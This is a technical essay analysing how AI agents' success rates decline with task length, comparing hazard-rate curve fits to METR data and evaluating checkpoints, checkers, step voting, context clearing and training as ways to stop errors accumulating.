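The parameter λ sets the overall scale of the hazard, which is proportional to t^(k − 1). The hazard is therefore constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. At k = 0.6, the fitted hazard drops by 24% each time the task length doubles.

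Every model had a fitted k below 1. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower λ, but Hamilton found no clear relationship between capability and k. He concluded that models "don't accumulate errors and get worse" but improve over time, although less than people do.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted the result and stopped preferring the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He now thinks the half-life model is too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

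The evidence doesn't settle whether a Weibull or a logistic curve is better. Hamilton's criterion favoured the Weibull for seven language models and the logistic for seven others, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR reached a similar result when it predicted an agent's success on each family of related tasks from its results on the other families. The Weibull and most of the logistic variants did about equally well. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in shape between models is noise.

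### How much the curves differ at high reliability

The curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon but diverge at the success rates that matter for unsupervised work. The table gives horizons as fractions of the 50% horizon, along with success rates on longer tasks. The logistic curve has β = 0.73, which gives it the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 2 × T50 | Success at 10 × T50 |
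|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (k = 1) | 0.32 | 1/69 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 0.28 | 1/110 | 27% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 35% | 6% |
| Logistic, β = 0.73 | 0.15 | 1/524 | 38% | 16% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 1/93,000 | 41% | 20% |

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes with a constant hazard, 15 seconds with the Weibull curve at k = 0.6, and 33 seconds with the matching logistic curve. Such figures may mean little, because the human row implies that a person with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half is 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second.

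Ord remarked that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic curve's. The difference is a factor of 2.2 in the table and about 2.5 in METR's fits for Opus 4.6. With k = 0.6 and equal 50% horizons, a factor of 20 would require the logistic curve's 80% horizon to be 0.29 times its 50% horizon, almost twice the Weibull's 80% horizon. The twentyfold difference is therefore possible only if the two curves also disagree at 80%. Ord's wider point still holds, because the range of plausible values for k has a much larger effect. Lowering k from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the 99% horizon by a factor of ten.

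METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the results would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the test, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

#### Checking the curves against published horizons

Several published pairs of 50% and 80% horizons allow a rough check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 can be calculated from the percentages in METR's note. Both horizons in each row come from the same version of the task suite, but the suite and the fitting changed between the earlier models and Opus 4.6.

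| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% predicted, constant hazard | 80% predicted, k = 0.6 | k that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 44 min | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min | 0.49 |

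The constant hazard overestimates the 80% horizon in every case, and by a factor of more than three for the last two models. But this compares one fitted curve with another. The only information about shape in the published pairs is METR's value of β, and k = 0.48 is the Weibull curve that comes closest to that value at two points.

Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k much like that of people, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon unremarkable. But in Hamilton's analysis its k was similar to other models', which puzzled Ord. The mismatch may have arisen because the two published horizons came from METR's older task suite. METR (2026) released a version with more tasks in January, and Hamilton reran his analysis with new data a few days later.

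The 80% horizon also depends heavily on failures that may have little to do with length. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them make the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to a perfect score on every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were better. The corresponding k rises from 0.49 to about 0.75.

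A fixed risk of failure can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10% of runs fail regardless of task length, perhaps because of a misread instruction or a faulty tool, and that the rest have a constant hazard. The 80% horizon is then 0.20 of the 50% horizon, the same ratio as in a Weibull curve with k = 0.7. This agent has no 99% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 90%, however short the task.

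### Do agents become more reliable as they work?

Hamilton and Ord describe a hazard that falls as a task goes on, but METR's data don't measure how the hazard changes within a run. A pass or fail at the end of a ten-hour task doesn't show when the run went wrong. The fitted curve compares agents' success on ten-minute tasks and on different, ten-hour tasks. Hamilton acknowledges part of this problem, warning that task length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in the data.

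Mixed difficulty can produce the same curve even if the hazard never changes within any task. In the earlier example with Beta(1, 99) error rates, the average success rate of 99/(99 + H) is exactly METR's logistic curve, with a 50% horizon of 99 steps and β = 1. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A mixture of constant hazards can likewise reproduce any Weibull curve with k between 0 and 1. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. If it is correct, his original model would still hold for each individual task.

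METR's repeated attempts show that tasks vary a great deal in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

This affects how well we should expect agents to do on longer tasks. Suppose that GPT-5's chances of success on the three groups are 100%, 0% and 50%, and that every task doubles in length at the same difficulty. The average success rate falls from 50% to (100% + 0% + 25%)/3, or 42%, whereas the half-life model predicts 25%. On a task from the mixed group, the rate falls from 50% to 25%, as the model predicts.

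#### Why every model has a k below 1

Ord found it persuasive that k was below 1 for all the models, but these results aren't independent confirmations, because the models attempted largely the same tasks. If the suite mixes easy and hard tasks, or has errors in its task lengths, k will tend to be lower for every model.

The task lengths contain substantial errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors flatten the curve of success against task length, because tasks with overestimated lengths look too easy for their length and tasks with underestimated lengths look too hard.

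METR tried to correct for errors in the task lengths by adding more noise to them, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizons were 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, which raises the matching k from 0.49 to 0.63. METR considers the correction very uncertain, but the rise in k suggests that some of the apparent fall in the hazard comes from timing errors.

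Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This plateau seems more likely to come from a peculiarity in the choice of tasks than from changes in the hazard within runs, because agents would then have to almost never fail between minute 2 and minute 30 and then start failing again.

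#### The human curve

People's lower k has similar problems. According to the blog emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper, people could fail by submitting a wrong answer, giving up, or running out of time after eight hours, whereas agents failed only by submitting wrong answers. If people abandoned unfamiliar tasks at about the same rate regardless of task length, the human curve would start lower and then fall slowly. A Weibull fit would then give a low k for reasons unrelated to correcting mistakes.

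Better error correction wouldn't necessarily lower k. In the three-state model of recovery, a higher recovery rate reduces the long-run hazard but doesn't make the hazard fall over time. A low k would require people to get better at avoiding or repairing errors as a task went on.

#### The case for a falling hazard

People and agents might both become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Much of the risk may lie in understanding what the task requires, finding the right files and getting the software to run. An agent that has done all this has fewer ways left to fail. Hamilton similarly argues that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. METR's data are compatible with this explanation, and the hazard could really fall during a task even if tasks also vary in difficulty.

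The two explanations predict different results when a particular task is made longer. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its repeated runs on a two-hour task, and someone extends the task to four hours of the same kind of work. If the hazard is constant within tasks, the agent should complete the longer version 25% of the time. If the hazard falls during the run with k = 0.6, it should complete it 35% of the time. In a similar test, Zhao compared repeated runs in METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

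### Success rates at OpenAI

Figures from OpenAI's research staff show the same slow decline outside a benchmark. The Russian technology site iXBT reported them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks unaided"). The table also gives the half-life model's prediction for the longer tasks, assuming they are twice as long as the shorter ones.

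| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Predicted for 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% |

In both months, success on the longer tasks was well above the prediction, and a Weibull curve with k of about 0.45 would fit either pair. The same curve implies poor reliability on short tasks. If the October rate of 46% applies to tasks of about 2 hours 50 minutes, a constant hazard gives an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, and k = 0.45 gives about 11 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the actual 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that this is 33 times shorter than a projection based on METR's benchmark.

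These tasks were even more varied than METR's. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run models. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. If staff gave agents long tasks mainly in areas where agents already did well, the success rate would fall slowly with task length even if the hazard within each task were constant.

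## Ways to stop errors from accumulating

Whether or not success decays geometrically, a long task fails because of an error that nobody prevented, caught or repaired. Suppose an agent has a step error rate p of 1% and works on a task of H = 1,000 steps, where any uncorrected error ruins the result. By the geometric formula, it succeeds 0.004% of the time, and an average run contains ten wrong steps. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to average only about 0.1 uncorrected errors per run, a hundred times fewer.

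If errors are rare and independent, the success rate is approximately

e^(−H × p × f × w),

where f is the share of errors that get past the checks on each step, and w is the share of those that the agent never repairs afterwards. The unaided agent has f = w = 1. Checking and voting reduce f, while training can reduce p or w. Because the quantities multiply, a tenfold reduction in any one of them helps as much as a tenfold reduction in another, and two such reductions together would be enough for 90%.

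### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the prompt and the environment that the agent can return to. Checkpoints limit how much correct work is lost when a check finds an error, but they don't make errors less frequent.

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 1,000-step task right. If it has no checkpoints and starts again whenever a perfect check at the end of the task finds an error, it needs 1/0.99^1,000 attempts on average, or about 23,000, which is about 23 million steps. With a perfect check and a checkpoint after every step, it repeats only the steps that were wrong. Each step then takes 1/0.99 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 1,010 steps, including repeats.

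With a checkpoint every m steps, the task takes an average of H/0.99^m step attempts. Checks also take time, so checking after every step isn't always best. The last column of the table assumes that one check takes as long as ten steps, as running a set of software tests might.

| Steps between checkpoints | Step attempts | Total cost in steps, if a check costs ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 11,111 |
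| 10 | 1,106 | 2,211 |
| 25 | 1,286 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 2,732 | 3,005 |
| 1,000 | 23.2 million | 23.4 million |

In this example, checking about every 27 steps minimizes the total number of steps. In general, the best interval is roughly the square root of c/p, where c is the number of steps a check takes, so a more reliable agent can go longer between checks.

### Checkers that miss errors

Real checkers make mistakes too. Suppose a checker accepts a share f of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one. An attempt at a step then has three possible outcomes:

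- The step is correct and the checker accepts it, with probability 1 − p.
- The step is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability pf.
- The step is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability p(1 − f). The agent tries again.

The agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a step, so the error rate among accepted steps is

pf / (1 − p + pf).

At f = 5%, this is 0.0005/0.9905, or about 0.05%, and the agent completes the 1,000-step task about 60% of the time.

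| Share of wrong steps accepted, f | Remaining error rate | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no checker) | 1% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.20% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 99% |

A checker that misses one error in 20 is therefore about as useful as cutting the agent's error rate by a factor of 20. The same checker is almost useless if it checks only the finished task. Only 0.004% of complete runs are correct, but the checker accepts 5% of the incorrect ones, so more than 99.9% of the results it accepts are wrong.

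Rejecting correct steps also does harm. If the checker rejects a share g of them, the odds that an accepted step is wrong are

p/(1 − p) × f/(1 − g).

With f = 5% and g = 50%, success falls from 60% to 36% because the agent makes about twice as many attempts, and each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong step to get through. If f = 1 − g, the checker accepts right and wrong steps equally often, so it has no effect on reliability.

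The calculation also assumes that every step is equally hard. If the agent gets one step wrong 90% of the time, retrying with f = 5% still leaves a 31% chance of accepting a wrong answer there. If the agent always gets it wrong, the checker will accept a wrong answer after 20 attempts on average. Limiting retries helps with such steps. If the checker never rejects correct work, an ordinary step will be rejected three times in a row less than once in a million times, so three rejections are strong evidence of a problem that more attempts won't solve. If the agent then stops and asks a person, it will avoid silently accepting a wrong answer about 86% of the time at a step it always gets wrong.

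#### How good are checkers today?

No study gives f for agents in general. The six models that Rahman and colleagues tested were poor at locating the first mistake in a run, but this doesn't measure f, because a model can notice an error and still point to the wrong step. The models were also biased when asked only whether a run had failed. Some flagged too many correct runs, and others missed real failures.

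Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, to locate mistakes. They used it to choose the best of several complete runs by the same agent:

| Benchmark | Success with one run | Success when Scout chooses | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (bioinformatics) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

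Scout wasn't trained on BixBench's subject, so the small gain there suggests that some of what it learned carries over to new fields. Choosing among complete runs works only if at least one of them is correct, so it helps most when the agent usually succeeds anyway. In the 1,000-step example, ten runs would include a correct one only 0.04% of the time. Checking individual steps could help much more, but these results don't show how well Scout would do that during a run.

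### Voting on each step

If no checker is available, an agent can attempt the same step several times and take the most common answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to get a small language model through more than a million steps without an error.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a stack of disks has to be moved from one peg to another using a third peg. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for the 20 disks in this test. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks (at most 63 moves), and success fell to zero beyond that.

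Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
2. The model replies with the next move and the positions that result from it.
3. A program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, for example because a disk is missing, and asks for another.
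4. The program counts identical replies until one has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning positions and move go into the prompt for the next step.

#### The success formula

Let a be the probability that a vote is correct, and suppose all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Voting stops when either the right or the wrong answer is k votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one, we get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (a/(1 − a))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair of sequences, so it is also the ratio between the chances of a right and a wrong decision. One of the two must eventually win, so the probability of a right decision is

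1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)^k).

A task of H steps needs H right decisions. If they are independent, it succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − a)/a)^k)^(−H).

This confirms the formula from Meyerson and colleagues, who write p for a and s for H. Voting improves on a single answer only if a is above 50% or, when wrong answers differ from one another, if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one.

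The table applies the formula to votes that are right 99% of the time. At k = 1, the first answer always wins, so there is no voting.

| Required lead, k | Success on 1,000 steps | Success on 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | effectively 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90% | effectively 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 99.999% | 99% | 4.08 |

For the 1,000-step task, a lead of two votes is enough for 90% success and takes about 2,040 calls. A checker that misses 1% of errors would achieve the same success rate with similar compute, if each check takes as much compute as an attempt.

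Raising the required lead by one vote cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99. The lead needed for a given success rate therefore grows only with the logarithm of H, and the total cost grows as H × ln H.

Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3 to give at least a 95% chance of completing the puzzle. According to the formula, k = 3 achieves this only if the error rate per vote is at most about 0.36%. The actual rate was lower, on the order of one in 1,000 for replies of normal length.

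#### What the run cost

A lead of three requires at least three valid votes at each step, so the run needed more than 3.1 million calls. Very few steps needed many more votes, so the first three rounds made up nearly all the calls.

Meyerson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 mini saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Neither the model with the lowest price per token nor the most accurate model was the cheapest for the whole task. Less accurate models need more votes, and an expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake, because the puzzle has so many steps.

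Using one call per step was essential. If each reply covered m steps, it would count as a vote for the right answer only if all m steps were correct. Under the paper's assumptions, this multiplies the cost by about 1/a^(m − 1), where a is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, the factor is 1.1 for replies of ten steps and 2.7 for replies of 100. It is about 23,000 for replies that cover an entire 1,000-step task, so voting on complete solutions costs about as much as repeating the task until it succeeds.

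#### Why the puzzle suits this method

The model needs no history beyond the current positions of the disks and the previous move. Each step has exactly one correct answer under the supplied strategy, so a program can count votes by checking whether replies are identical. The steps are also similar in difficulty and their correct answers are known, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the model's accuracy cheaply before the full run. Nothing irreversible happens during voting.

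Few real tasks have all these properties. Two programmers may fix the same fault with different code, so voting on software requires a way to recognise equivalent answers. The steps in a research project depend on what earlier steps discover, so often nobody can list them in advance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They were testing whether a model can carry out a known plan without slips, and they leave open how many important tasks can be divided in this way.

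They also report a preliminary experiment in which GPT-4.1 mini had to divide the task itself. It split multiplication problems into smaller ones, voting on both the splits and the results. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can work without a supplied plan, but multiplication has exact answers and an obvious way to divide the work.

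### Errors that every copy makes

Voting among copies of an agent removes errors only if the copies make them on different steps. Suppose each copy errs on 1% of steps, and a tenth of those errors come from causes that affect every copy, such as a misleading file. All the copies are then wrong on the same 0.1% of steps, so the success rate over 1,000 steps can't exceed 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, however many copies vote. A majority vote of three copies reaches 29%, because the errors they don't share still sometimes coincide. If all the errors were independent, the same vote would reach 74%.

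A checker has the same limit if it misses the errors with shared causes. If a misleading file causes 10% of the errors and the checker relies on the same file, f is at least 10%, even if the checker catches every other error.

#### How close the million-step run came to failing

Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors repeat by giving the model the same 10,000 steps twice. No step was wrong both times, which suggests that errors rarely repeat but doesn't prove it. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each pass would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a 25% chance of recurring, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no overlap.

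The full run showed that some errors recur. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at no more than one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted very long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply reduced it. The error rate rose to around 10% in replies longer than about 700 tokens, and in one of these the model kept reconsidering which moves were legal until it reached the length limit. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, so discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of steps with two wrong votes.

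Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies moved disk 13 instead, because the model had mistaken the bottom disk on another peg for the top one. The published examples of wrong replies make the same move but describe the resulting positions differently, so they counted as votes for different answers. If the descriptions had matched, those votes would have counted together against the right answer.

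The run's success does limit how common errors of this kind could have been. If a wrong answer had been the model's most likely output at three steps in a million on average, the run would have had about a 4% chance of finishing without an error. That limit applies only to one model and one very regular puzzle.

#### When voting hardly helps

Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped much less in their running-sum task. At each turn, they sampled several answers from Gemma3 12B and took the most common one, using about as many tokens as the model would have used to reason step by step. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, and the model did far better when it used the tokens for reasoning.

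One possible reason is that every copy read the same history, including any earlier mistakes. Another is that the model had to answer without reasoning, so the right answer may not have been the most common one at difficult turns. In the Hanoi run, by contrast, the model reasoned in every reply and was given only positions that had already won a vote. More votes don't help when most copies get the answer wrong, as they did at the hard steps in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles.

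Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. Either could help with a misreading like the one at step 10,241, but not with false information in the prompt itself.

### Clearing the context

Another approach is to remove old material from the prompt so that earlier mistakes can't affect later steps. The evidence on this appears to conflict. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B worked reliably for longer when its prompt contained only the most recent turns, and the benefit grew as they kept fewer turns. But Mittal found that success fell more steeply with task length when the prompt was shortened. At the rates Mittal measured, lengthening a task from 2 to 32 operations would cut the odds of success to about a sixteenth of their original value with a shortened prompt and a sixth with a full one.

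The studies removed different things:

| Study | Removed from the prompt | Kept in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | All but the latest turns | The latest running total and the dictionary of values | More turns completed reliably |
| Mittal | Older turns, including the model's earlier work | Recent turns and a record of the current state | Steeper decline in success |
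| Meyerson and colleagues | All history except the previous move | The strategy, the previous move and every disk's position | Error rate per step stayed about the same as the puzzle grew |

In the running-sum task, the latest total includes everything added so far, so the model needs nothing else from older turns. (The dictionary must have stayed in the prompt, since the model couldn't do the task without it.) The current disk positions serve the same purpose in the Hanoi puzzle.

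Mittal's tasks also have a state that a short note could record completely, such as a list of account balances. But the paper doesn't explain what the carried state contained or how it was produced. If a program had supplied the correct balances at every turn, each turn would have been a separate, fairly easy calculation, and it would be hard to explain why success fell more steeply. The record was therefore probably incomplete or written by the model itself. If the model wrote it, a mistake in the record would persist after the turns needed to correct it had been dropped.

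Sinha and colleagues' result also has a gap, because a short window both removes old mistakes and shortens the prompt, and either could help. Any increase in the share of error-free runs must come from the shorter prompt, since those runs have no mistakes to remove. A short window also leaves a wrong total in place, so it can prevent new mistakes without correcting the result.

Clearing the context is probably safe when the next step depends only on a short record of the current state and something other than the agent's memory can confirm that record. In Serval's counting task, a reminder of the correct count returned the model to the right value, even with the whole faulty history still in its prompt. A coding agent could reread the files and rerun the tests before discarding its old notes. It is much harder to write a complete record of why an agent rejected three earlier designs, and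 an agent that forgets the reasons may try those designs again.

### Training

Better training could lower the step error rate, but the reduction would have to be large. Halving p to 0.5% raises the success rate on the 1,000-step task only from 0.004% to 0.7%. A 90% success rate would require an error rate of 0.01%, or an agent that repairs 99% of its errors.

#### Longer demonstrations

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied how much of a long demonstration an agent should learn from. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate a stronger model working in a command-line terminal. They cut off each demonstration after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, then gave the trained models eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench.

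The table divides successful attempts according to whether a particular failure occurred during the run and the agent had to recover from it.

| Training length (tokens) | Successful attempts | Successes without the failure | Successes after recovering from it | Tasks solved at least once | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 17 | 61 | 24 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 25 | 22 |
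| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 29 | 35 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 27 | 83 | 26 | 51 |

From the shortest to the longest demonstrations, successes that involved recovery rose from 61 to 83, and successes without the failure rose from 17 to 27. The share of successes that involved recovery therefore fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. Dang and colleagues take the increase in recoveries as a sign that longer demonstrations teach agents to diagnose and repair errors. This is plausible, because most repairs would appear late in a demonstration. But the results show only that the agents became better overall. To tell whether their recovery rate rose, we would also need to know how often they met the failure and did *not* recover.

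The gains stopped at 12,000 tokens. With the longest demonstrations, successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction, compared with 10.8 at 12,000 tokens. Dang and colleagues suggest that these agents persisted with actions they no longer needed. They say the gains levelled off because, although longer demonstrations show behaviour that short ones omit, the late stages of different tasks have less in common, so the model needs more examples to learn from them.

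Choosing which long demonstrations to train on improved results. The method first trains the model on the short beginnings of all the demonstrations, then continues training only on the later parts to which the resulting model assigns the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, the number of successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts rose from 9 to 14. Using only half of the long demonstrations still gave 122 successes and cut training time by 23%. The method also raised successes from 64 to 73 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench and from 137 to 155 on a third benchmark.

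The selection may have worked partly because it favoured situations that the smaller model could reach by itself. That would reduce the mismatch between training and use that DAgger was designed to correct. But the stronger model produced all the demonstrations, so they contain its mistakes and repairs, not the smaller model's.

#### Practice at recovery

Hu and colleagues trained their desktop agent on examples of recovery. This raised its completion rate on tasks restarted immediately after an error by only 3.5 percentage points. Even if all of that increase came from better repairs, success in the 1,000-step example would still be below 0.01%. The effect on ordinary errors may be larger, because their sample left out errors that agents had undone.

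A good check on each step produces a much larger gain than these. A checker that catches 95% of errors raises the example's success rate from 0.004% to 60% without any change to the agent. Training the checker may also be worthwhile, since Rahman and colleagues' Scout, with only 4 billion parameters, improved the results of much larger agents.

### Independent checks and reversible actions

Retrying a step helps only if the error is detected and the agent can return to the state before the first attempt. Both conditions often seem hard to meet, based on the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

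According to the annotations, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored might have helped in 74% of runs, and a precise statement of the task, fixed at the start, in 67%. These figures are a language model's judgements. Nobody reran the agents with these controls, and a judge might still have missed an error it could have seen.

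Adding a verifier isn't enough if it relies on the same information as the worker. In 44 of the 95 runs, a verifier approved something wrong. Sometimes it accepted an invented fact, and sometimes it repeated the worker's faulty reasoning from the same inputs. In other cases, the task had been garbled before it reached the agents, and the verifier approved a solution to the wrong problem. Running a program's tests, querying a database or comparing the result with the user's original request can catch such errors because these checks don't depend on the agent's account of what happened. They can still fail if the agent wrote the tests or changed the database.

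Rollback is also limited by whether an agent's actions can be undone. Wang and colleagues cite work in which agents restored from a checkpoint repeated actions that had already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software can avoid this by attaching a key to each request so that the receiving service can detect repeats. But an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so the wording may change, and a key derived from the new wording may not match the original key.

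Suppose that ten of the 1,000 steps in the example are irreversible and that an error in any of them ruins the task. Even if checks and retries made every other step perfect, the agent would succeed at most 90% of the time (0.99^10). With 100 irreversible steps, the limit is 37%. The agent can raise this limit by having each irreversible action checked before carrying it out. A checker that misses 5% of errors would raise the limit to 99.5% for ten irreversible steps and 95% for 100.
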